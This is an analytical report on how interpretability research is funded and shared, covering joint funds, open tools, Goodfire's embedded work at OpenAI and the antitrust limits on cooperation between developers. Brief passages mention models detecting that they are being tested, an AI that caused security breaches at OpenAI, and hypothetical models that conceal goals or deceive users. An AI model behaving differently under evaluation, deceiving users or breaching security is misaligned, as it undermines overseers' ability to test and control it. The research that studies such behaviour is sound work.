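The Institute ran the competition in two stages. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the Institute's "research sponsors" assessed. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether the research was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. More than 800 proposals arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 made the shortlist.

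Each shortlisted team then spent a few weeks improving its plan and budget with a sponsor. Sponsors took no part in the final assessment because they might have argued for projects they had helped to shape. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The project funded 60 proposals, about 7% of those it received.

The average grant was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects. Later contributions nearly doubled that number, and OpenAI's share alone was enough for about 12. OpenAI joined after the experts had done most of their work, and its money went to proposals they had already vetted. This is a practical way for a developer to join a fund late, because it doesn't have to renegotiate what the fund should study.

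### What the backers can influence

OpenAI states that its money does not affect how the Alignment Project selects research. The project's rules allow backers more influence than that, since each may review and score applications by its own criteria. Backers can also fund particular projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that the research organisation CIFAR funded four Canadian researchers through the Alignment Project. Two of them work at Amii and will each receive $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend.

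The Alignment Project is therefore partly a pooled fund and partly a shared application process that lets each backer choose which projects to fund. A developer could use that choice to favor research close to its own interests. It would be directing only its own money, but if every backer did this, useful work that was no backer's first choice would go unfunded. The Institute has not said which projects each company's money supports.

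Some of the advisers have ties to donors or applicants. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and was already an adviser when the project launched, seven months before OpenAI contributed. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is separate from choosing grants. The Institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

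### Ownership and publication

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that grant recipients own whatever they invent, and that the Alignment Project gets a non-exclusive, royalty-free, worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. SRC takes a similar licence but also claims rights to some earlier inventions, whereas the Institute's summary mentions only inventions made with the grant.

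The publication rules are looser than the SGC's. The Institute decides case by case whether to restrict a project's publications, based partly on who funds it, and tells researchers to check with their funder before releasing results. For-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and their investors may want to keep commercially valuable findings private. Academics will presumably still publish most of their findings, but a start-up's interpretability tool could become an ordinary product despite coming from a programme supported by public money.

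The funding terms favour established institutions and short projects. The Institute normally pays monthly for work already done, once the recipient has reported on its milestones, so a small nonprofit may need savings to get started. The Institute recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it funds them directly. Those periods are long enough to build a benchmark or test a monitor, but short for the basic research that developers have become less willing to fund themselves.

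### How much went to interpretability

Interpretability was within the Alignment Project's scope from the start, but the Institute's announcement does not break the 60 grants down by subject. The three projects it describes in detail are on other subjects. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems. A Stanford team is working on a training method whose results are easier to predict.

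A fourth grant is closer to interpretability research. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that five of its researchers will spend two years studying how models detect that they are being tested. White-box methods have already proved useful for studying this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the team could also study it through the models' answers.

Without a full breakdown, the amount spent on interpretability can only be estimated as a range. If between a tenth and a third of the £27 million went to interpretability, the total would be $3.6 million to $12 million at OpenAI's exchange rate. Spread over two years, that would be 1.5% to 5% of even the lowest estimate given earlier for annual global spending on interpretability.

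The true share may well be near the bottom of that range. The organisers write in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that they chose to focus on areas they think the AI safety community underrates, and interpretability is already one of the more popular areas. OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. It thinks frontier developers are better placed to do work that needs access to frontier models and a lot of computing power.

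That division of labour makes sense for much of alignment research, but it leaves a gap in interpretability. Alignment Project grantees can get cloud computing and credits for commercial models, but neither fund offers white-box access to a frontier model, even though the companies that could grant it are among the donors.

### Commitment, renewal and independence

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
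|---|---|---|
| Announced total | Just over $10 million | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Developers and cloud companies that contributed | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Who runs it | Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
| Announced duty to contribute again | None | None |
| Renewal | Stated size unchanged since 2023 | Second round unlikely in 2026 |
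| Results | Public, under the first round's terms | Publication decided case by case |

The Forum called the $10 million "initial funding" in 2023, but three years later it still gives the fund's size as "$10 million+". SEMATECH's members, by contrast, owed dues every year and had to give two years' notice before leaving. If each of the Forum's four founders paid SEMATECH's maximum dues of $15 million a year, not adjusted for inflation, together they would owe $60 million a year. That is about six times the total that they and the philanthropists have announced for the AI Safety Fund.

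The Alignment Project has also struggled to continue. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect one. A later notice in the Institute's *The Alignment Project* says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher deciding whether to hire a PhD student would have good reason to treat either fund as a one-off.

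Neither fund has a rule against free riding. Google can read whatever the Alignment Project's researchers publish, and so can developers that have paid into neither fund. OpenAI still gave $7.5 million to a fund that already existed, although the simplest model of voluntary contributions predicts that a firm will give less once others have paid. But OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute about every 80 minutes in 2026, so goodwill alone could have justified the gift. The gift is therefore weak evidence that developers would pay for a fund large enough to affect their budgets.

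The Alignment Project is more independent than the AI Safety Fund. Since Meridian closed, the Fund's largest corporate donors have controlled it through their own industry body, the Forum, which does not name the people who reviewed the latest proposals. The Alignment Project's donors have to work through a government institute with its own panel and board. However, the Institute relies on developers for early access to their models, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. It is also exposed to changes in government priorities, as SRC was when it lost its federal award.

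### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon make a more lasting joint commitment, but for a different purpose. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

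Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had initially wanted federal oversight, but according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, but without a similar law, an AI developer could refuse to join the new authority or leave it.

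*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Its planners had not agreed whether it should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some such testing. Membership was also unsettled, and the planners did not expect to include Meta or many makers of open models in the first evaluations.

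By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch, a list of members or a scale of dues. The reports do not mention any role in funding research. Hassabis wrote that the money would need to be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, but he wanted it for technical staff and the computing power to run large tests. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Competition law will limit what the companies can agree on.

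A standard sets the tests a model must pass, whereas a research fund pays people to invent better tests. The authority could still affect spending on interpretability by requiring a white-box audit before every release. Each developer would then have to build or buy the tools, and might find it cheaper to share the cost. But the authority could hardly set a demanding pass mark yet, because current tools are too unreliable. It would also compete with interpretability teams for experienced staff, which could leave less expertise for research in its first years.

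## Open interpretability tools and a supplier shared by rivals

Rival developers already use some of the same interpretability tools without belonging to a fund. Google DeepMind and Anthropic give tools away, universities and nonprofits run free services, and the start-up Goodfire sells its expertise to several companies. The free tools reach far more researchers, but they work only on open models. Goodfire is sending staff into OpenAI to study private models.

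### Google's Gemma Scope

Gemma is a family of open models that Google publishes alongside its private Gemini models. Few academics can afford to train sparse autoencoders for every layer of such a model. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and released them as Gemma Scope. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI developer.

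Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists sparse autoencoders for every layer, with extra versions for Google's chat models. The set also includes transcoders, which use a small number of features to predict a layer's output from its input. A researcher who wants to know which features are active when Gemma refuses a request can download the right tool instead of training one.

To make the second set, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained tools with more than a trillion weights in total. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost $2.2 million a month. A year's funding for one of SRC's new university projects, $270,000, would pay for less than four days of storage. Google probably paid less than the cloud price because it owns its data centres and did not need to keep the data for long, but it also had to pay for the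 training.

Google released the first set under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the tools, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The release gives Google's competitors little advantage because the tools fit only Gemma. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma can't be used to interpret Claude, whose activations have a different length and meaning. In return, outsiders look for faults in Google's models at their own expense, and Google can apply what they learn to Gemini.

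Users of a free tool have no say in whether its maker continues it. Google DeepMind's team had already made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2, so academics who build on the tools can't count on a third version.

### Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools

In May 2025 Anthropic released a library for tracing circuits in open models, under a licence that allows commercial use. The library replaces part of the model with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret than the original units. To trace the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, a researcher would run the model once and hold its attention pattern fixed. This pattern determines which earlier words the model draws on at each step.

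With the pattern fixed, the direct effect of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the first feature's activation and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to the second feature's input. The library calculates these effects for all the active features, drops the small ones and draws the rest as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

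The graph is only a hypothesis, because transcoders reproduce the model imperfectly and the method does not explain the attention pattern. The researcher can test the graph by suppressing the Texas feature in the original model and checking whether the model still answers "Austin".

Anthropic's library can use transcoders from the first Gemma Scope, so a student can apply Anthropic's method to Google's model without a contract with either company. In August 2025, researchers from both companies, Goodfire and two nonprofits published a joint assessment of the method. Anthropic did not release the transcoders it trained on Claude, which would be of little use without Claude's weights. Anthropic has good reasons to share the method, because outsiders improve it and some people who learn it may later join the company.

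### Public and nonprofit services

Neuronpedia, a free website that a small nonprofit runs on grants, lets people use these tools without programming. A visitor can type a sentence into an open model, see which features become active, look up other passages that activate them, and turn a feature up or down to see how the answer changes. The site hosts a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 and displays the graphs from Anthropic's library.

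The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large AI models running on shared machines and lets researchers send experiments to them, so researchers don't need enough hardware to run the models themselves. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which would fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before the model processed any text. The US National Science Foundation has supported NDIF with a $9 million grant, so academics can use it for free.

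Suppose a student suspects that a large open model can detect when it is being tested. The student writes a short program on a laptop that specifies the model, a layer and 200 prompts, half of which look like tests. Following the program, NDIF runs the prompts, records the activations at that layer, averages them for each half and subtracts one average from the other. It sends only the difference, a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers, back to the laptop. In a second experiment, the student can subtract this difference from the model's activations as it runs and see whether the model behaves worse, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

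A developer could in principle let outsiders study a private model without releasing its weights. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) proposes running outsiders' code beside the model while the owner keeps the weights, monitors use and limits downloads. If each user could download only one gigabyte a day, one user would need more than two years to copy an 800-gigabyte model. Users could still learn some details that developers of private models usually don't disclose, such as the width of the network, which is revealed by the length of a single activation.

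No frontier developer appears to have opened its private models through NDIF. In March 2025, David Bau and colleagues complained that research on reasoning models had concentrated on R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI did not let outsiders see its models' internal workings. They had an interest in the matter, since Bau directs NDIF and they recommended sustained funding for it. OpenAI has since published the weights of some weaker models, but the complaint still holds for the strongest ones.

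Open weights are not enough to answer some interpretability questions. In September 2026 the nonprofit research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights.

### AI Forge

In June 2026, the US government announced a larger programme, AI Forge, which will pay universities to work on interpretability, on keeping AI systems under human control, and on making them resistant to attack. DARPA, the NSF and CAISI (the government centre that tests AI models) govern it, and a nonprofit will administer it. Griffin (2026) reports in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* that grants will range from about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year.

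The government has not disclosed the total budget. Griffin guesses that the programme could support 20 to 60 projects at a time, which would cost $15 million to $180 million a year. If a third went to interpretability, that would be $5 million to $60 million a year, close to the range assumed earlier for all public programmes. AI Forge's grants, like the Alignment Project's, are short for basic research, and the programme will revise its list of 15 research challenges every six months.

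Grant recipients are expected to share their results with the other participants, "preferably through open-source licensing approaches". Griffin calls open-source sharing mandatory, but the quoted wording states only a preference. Results that only participants can use would be a club good, and outsiders would benefit only from results the universities released publicly. Frontier developers are supposed to take part in the forum, but the terms Griffin describes do not require them to let universities inspect their models.

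### Goodfire's investors and customers

Goodfire has raised more money than any of these public services is known to have received. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Dario Amodei called interpretability research "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, believed this was Anthropic's first investment in another company, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

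In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Salesforce's venture fund and Eric Schmidt, who had also given to the AI Safety Fund, among the investors. It doesn't name Anthropic, though Anthropic presumably still holds its earlier shares.

Goodfire's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Arc Institute, a nonprofit that has built an AI model of DNA. In a model built by another partner, Prima Mente, Goodfire found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. It has also worked with Anthropic on research into how Claude computes its answers. Ho's main argument for keeping Goodfire independent is that it can compare language models with models of images, video and genes, whereas a developer's own team mostly studies that developer's models.

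Goodfire's services can also improve a customer's product. The company used interpretability during training to halve the rate at which one language model made things up, and its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises its platform, Silico, as a way to make models more capable as well as easier to understand. A developer that paid for such an improvement would have good reason to keep it from competitors, so part of what Goodfire sells is unlikely to be precompetitive.

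### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

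The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February, more than three times the highest estimate given earlier for annual interpretability spending worldwide, and more than 600 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. OpenAI was evidently willing to consider spending far more on a team it would own than on research it would share. The comparison is imperfect, because a buyer can resell a company and often pays for it in shares.

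Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. On 16 November OpenAI instead announced Goodfire as one of four organisations that would place staff inside OpenAI. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, specialise in testing AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the arrangement, under which these staff can talk to the OpenAI employees responsible and see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs.

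Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to examine the models' internals, mainly to monitor training runs and find the causes of faults. Unlike Gemma Scope and NDIF, this arrangement will give researchers white-box access to some of the strongest private models, possibly before their release.

| Route | Who pays | Models researchers can inspect | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
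| Gemma Scope and circuit tracing | Google, Anthropic | Open models | Anyone |
| Neuronpedia and NDIF | Charitable and public funders | Open models | Anyone, once researchers publish |
| AI Forge | US government | No announced access to private models | Participants, and preferably everyone |
| Goodfire | Investors and customers | Open models and customers' private models | The customer, plus anyone for what Goodfire publishes |

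Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right, but it is less of a problem for interpretability research than for an independent audit, because a supplier can help a customer repair a model without publicly judging it.

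### What Goodfire may publish

Goodfire also plans to publish findings as the work progresses. The terms for the other organisations suggest the likely limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The team may publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

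In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but delaying publication of a general method would mainly keep other developers from using it.

Goodfire's published work will probably favour methods, since methods reveal little about a private model. OpenAI would have much more reason to object if Goodfire wanted to report, for example, that a particular batch of training data had taught a model to deceive users.

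### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

A supplier that works for competing developers has to convince each of them that it won't leak their secrets to the others. Goodfire passed an outside security audit in May 2026, and its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that the audit found no exceptions. This type of audit checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. It gives customers some assurance that strangers can't steal their data, but much less that a researcher won't carry what they learned from one customer to the next.

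OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules that address this problem more directly. Visitors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and the rules also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". If the period were six months, for example, a researcher who finished at OpenAI in March could not start working for a competitor until September.

Goodfire could also give each developer a separate team, but this would require many experts in a field that has few. In its 2025 *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If Goodfire had 20 people who could do this work, four developers would each get a team of only five. The teams would also have trouble warning one another about a fault that all four developers' models shared, although spotting such faults is one of the main reasons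 to use a common supplier.

Goodfire could follow imec's example by reusing general methods with every customer and keeping findings about private models confidential, but the methods and findings are sometimes hard to separate. A researcher who has seen a method fail on OpenAI's newest model will probably avoid it when working with the next customer, even without telling anyone why.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire complicates this further, because Anthropic now owns part of a company whose staff work inside its main competitor, OpenAI. Owning shares does not by itself entitle Anthropic to see customers' data, and OpenAI evidently considered the risk acceptable, though it might not have if Anthropic had controlled Goodfire.

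### If one developer bought the supplier

A purchase could end the sharing even if the new owner promised to keep serving everyone, because the owner's rivals might stop trusting the supplier. If OpenAI owned Goodfire, for example, Anthropic and Google would be very unlikely to let Goodfire's staff inspect their weights and training data.

The new owner might also prefer not to serve its competitors. Suppose three of them each pay Goodfire $50 million a year. Refusing their business would lose the owner $150 million a year, or about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $40 billion. Ignoring the cost of serving them, the owner would gain if refusing them raised its other revenue by more than $150 million. This seems plausible if Goodfire's methods make models noticeably more capable, but much less so if they only help to find rare faults.

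A purchase would have some benefits. The buyer could give Goodfire's researchers more chips and permanent access to its models, without negotiating over what they may see. The price would go to Goodfire's shareholders, presumably including Anthropic, and not directly to research. But a sale for $5 billion would encourage investors to back other interpretability start-ups, some of which might replace Goodfire as a shared supplier.

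Drug companies paid for public genetic data because they feared that someone else would own it, and AI developers might support open interpretability tools for the same reason. AI developers should have less to fear, though. A gene patent could have blocked every competitor from using a particular sequence, but a company that bought Goodfire could not take back published methods or stop other researchers from developing new ones. Anthropic and Google also have strong teams. Smaller developers and scientific customers such as Arc Institute would have more to lose, unless the buyer kept serving them because they posed no competitive threat.

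Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' financial interests. This legal form lets them justify refusing a high offer, as they apparently did with OpenAI's, but does not forbid them to accept one.

Customers could protect themselves better through their contracts. A developer could reserve the right to leave if a competitor bought Goodfire, and to keep a working copy of the software it had been using. A contract can guarantee that copy, but it can't oblige Goodfire's researchers to keep working for the new owner's competitors. Several developers could also fund more than one supplier, as SEMATECH did with equipment makers, so that no single acquisition would leave them without help.

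## What competition law allows rival developers to do

A contract with Goodfire involves one developer and one supplier, but a joint fund would be an agreement among competitors, which raises issues under competition law (antitrust law in the US). Competing firms improve their products and hold down prices because each could lose customers to the others, and an agreement can remove that pressure. The law is lenient towards joint research, so a fund that only paid for interpretability research would face little legal risk. It would face much more if its members also promised one another to hold back their models.

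### Two tests for agreements between rivals

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts use two tests to decide which agreements are illegal. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal per se. A plaintiff only has to prove that the firms agreed, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves break the law, but if they split the cost of testing a new oven, a court would ask how the arrangement affected the market for bread.

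Safety may not count as a benefit in this weighing. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably stops courts from accepting less competition in return for more safety. Joint interpretability research is easier to defend than an agreement to slow AI development, because it can make models more reliable, and courts count better products as a benefit.

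Joint research can still be a cover for collusion. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control patents to delay the technology. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for using technical meetings with Daimler to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Interpretability developers would face similar legal trouble if they used a joint fund to agree on how little safety work each would do.

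### The Acts of 1984 and 1993

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, was an early user. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Most of what an interpretability fund would do clearly falls within these categories.

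Under the Act, courts must judge a joint venture's research by the rule of reason, whether or not its members have registered. If they have registered, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, rather than the triple damages ordinarily awarded in antitrust cases.

To register, the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, stating who they are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a short notice. The members don't need approval, but they must report changes in membership within 90 days. A production venture gets the damages limit only if its main factories are in the United States and the firms' home countries treat American companies fairly.

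Suppose a court found that a venture had cost each of 10 million subscribers $12. Damages would ordinarily be tripled to $360 million, but a registered venture would owe $120 million plus legal costs and possibly interest. The court can also make a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case pay the venture's legal fees. Registration covers only activities within the scope of the notice, and it doesn't prevent the government from suing.

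The Act does not protect agreements to divide markets or to restrict what members produce or sell outside the venture. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. Some of these activities can still be legal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to them.

The Act generally doesn't protect a clause that restricts or requires members' other research, except where needed to stop misuse of confidential information or results. This matters for a fund meant to raise total spending, because SEMATECH's experience suggests that members might cut their own teams unless they promised to maintain them. Such a promise would probably fall outside the Act. A court would still be likely to apply the rule of reason, since the clause would increase research, but a fund that lost could owe triple damages. A public funder could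 avoid the problem by making each developer's matching grant conditional on that developer's own spending, so that the rivals wouldn't have to promise one another anything.

### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

Companies used to have more detailed advice, in guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2000. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work. A fund that included every frontier developer might have failed this test, depending on whether the agencies counted firms such as Goodfire among those groups.

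The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Comments were due by 24 April, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

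Developers can still ask the government about a specific plan. The Justice Department offers "business reviews", in which it tells companies how it would regard a proposed arrangement, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. Neither stops a private plaintiff from suing. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which suggests that past replies were slow.

### The European exemption

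European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts joint research that meets certain conditions, so that companies don't have to prove this each time. If the parties compete, their combined market share must not exceed 25% when they sign the agreement. This share is measured in the markets for existing products or technologies that the research could improve or replace. The exemption lasts as long as the research does, and for seven years after the first sale if the parties also exploit the results together.

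For example, two developers with 15% and 10% of the market could use the exemption, but including a third with 5% at the outset would take the group over the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together would almost certainly exceed the limit in any market for frontier models. Their joint research could still be legal, but they would have to assess for themselves whether it met the general conditions and be ready to defend that assessment.

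All parties must also have full access to the final results. A laboratory that gave findings about a private model only to that model's developer, as imec might, would probably need separate contracts for that work. Some clauses, including most limits on output or sales, remove the exemption from the whole agreement. A research fund's contract should therefore not include a promise to delay releases, because members could lose protection for the research as well.

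### Four acts in order of risk

| Act | Likely US treatment | Main danger | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling grants to universities | Rule of reason, with limited damages if registered | Side agreements on pay or hiring | Very low |
| Sharing tools | Rule of reason, with limited damages if registered | Shutting out firms that need the tools | Low |
| Sharing findings about unreleased models | Usually rule of reason, with protection only for what the research requires | Revealing release dates or commercial plans | Moderate |
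| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se, and outside the 1984 and 1993 Acts | Restricting output | High |

Pooling grants is the safest option because the developers remain free to compete in everything they sell, and the universities can publish the results. The danger is that members might add agreements that restrict competition. For example, interpretability researchers are scarce, so firms that lend staff to a joint programme may be tempted to promise not to recruit from one another. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies settled a government case over promises of this kind.

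Sharing tools carries little legal risk if anyone can use them. The risk rises if only the fund's members can use them, especially if those members dominate the market and outsiders can't compete without the tools. But limiting the tools to members also discourages free riding, so a fund faces a trade-off. Licensing them to outsiders at a reasonable price would reduce the legal risk while still giving firms some reason to join.

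A finding about an unreleased model can contain commercial information as well as science. For example, Anthropic might tell OpenAI that a certain training method made models conceal their goals, and OpenAI would learn something about safety. If Anthropic added that the fault would delay its next model until June, OpenAI would also learn that it could take longer over its own without falling behind. Members could reduce this risk by reporting to an independent body that removed dates, prices and product names before passing the finding on. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works.

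Delaying a release is the riskiest of the four because a model that nobody can buy is a plain restriction of output. The details matter, though. Felstead analyses four schemes that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 for pausing work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
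- Developers sign a contract to pause whenever any member's model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would call this illegal per se.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. The effect on output is similar, but an independent auditor and fixed tests would give the developers an arguable case for the rule of reason.
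- A law requires the pause. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

A developer can announce on its own that it won't release its next model until white-box tests are good enough to check it. If it makes that promise to rivals in return for theirs, it could face triple damages. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to output restrictions in unfamiliar industries, or where a product could not exist without some cooperation, as when football clubs agree on the rules of the game. But frontier developers already sell models without agreeing on release dates, so it would be hard to argue that their products require such an agreement.

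### Does antitrust deter safety research?

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can stop even lawful cooperation, because a company may decide that an investigation would cost more than its share of the benefit. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how" developers can work together on safety standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on publicly released ones. Felstead suggests this limit may reflect fear of regulators. That is possible, but both companies also had an obvious commercial reason not to show a rival an unreleased model.

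The evidence that existing law leaves enough room is stronger for joint research. Chipmakers have funded research together for decades, and developers set up the AI Safety Fund and contributed to the Alignment Project without an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, writes that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Registration is also cheap, so a developer that blamed antitrust for not funding university research would have to explain why filing a notice with two agencies would not have protected it enough.

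Fear of antitrust is a more plausible reason for not sharing findings about unreleased models, and it is well founded for agreements to delay releasing them. The agencies could make sharing easier by issuing new guidelines on which kinds of technical information they regard as safe to exchange. Felstead also suggests copying a 2015 cybersecurity law that exempted the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. To allow agreed delays, Felstead would have Congress amend the 1993 Act to permit restrictions on output that are demonstrably linked to a specific risk, under a transparent process with a time limit.

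### The fight over an exemption

These proposals became a political issue in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, though Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

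Six days later, four subscribers sued the four companies in California on behalf of paying customers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, so their case depends on proving an agreement. Public replies that welcome a general idea, without dates or commitments, look like weak evidence of an agreement. The lawsuit could still make developers' lawyers more cautious about joint projects unrelated to slowing down.

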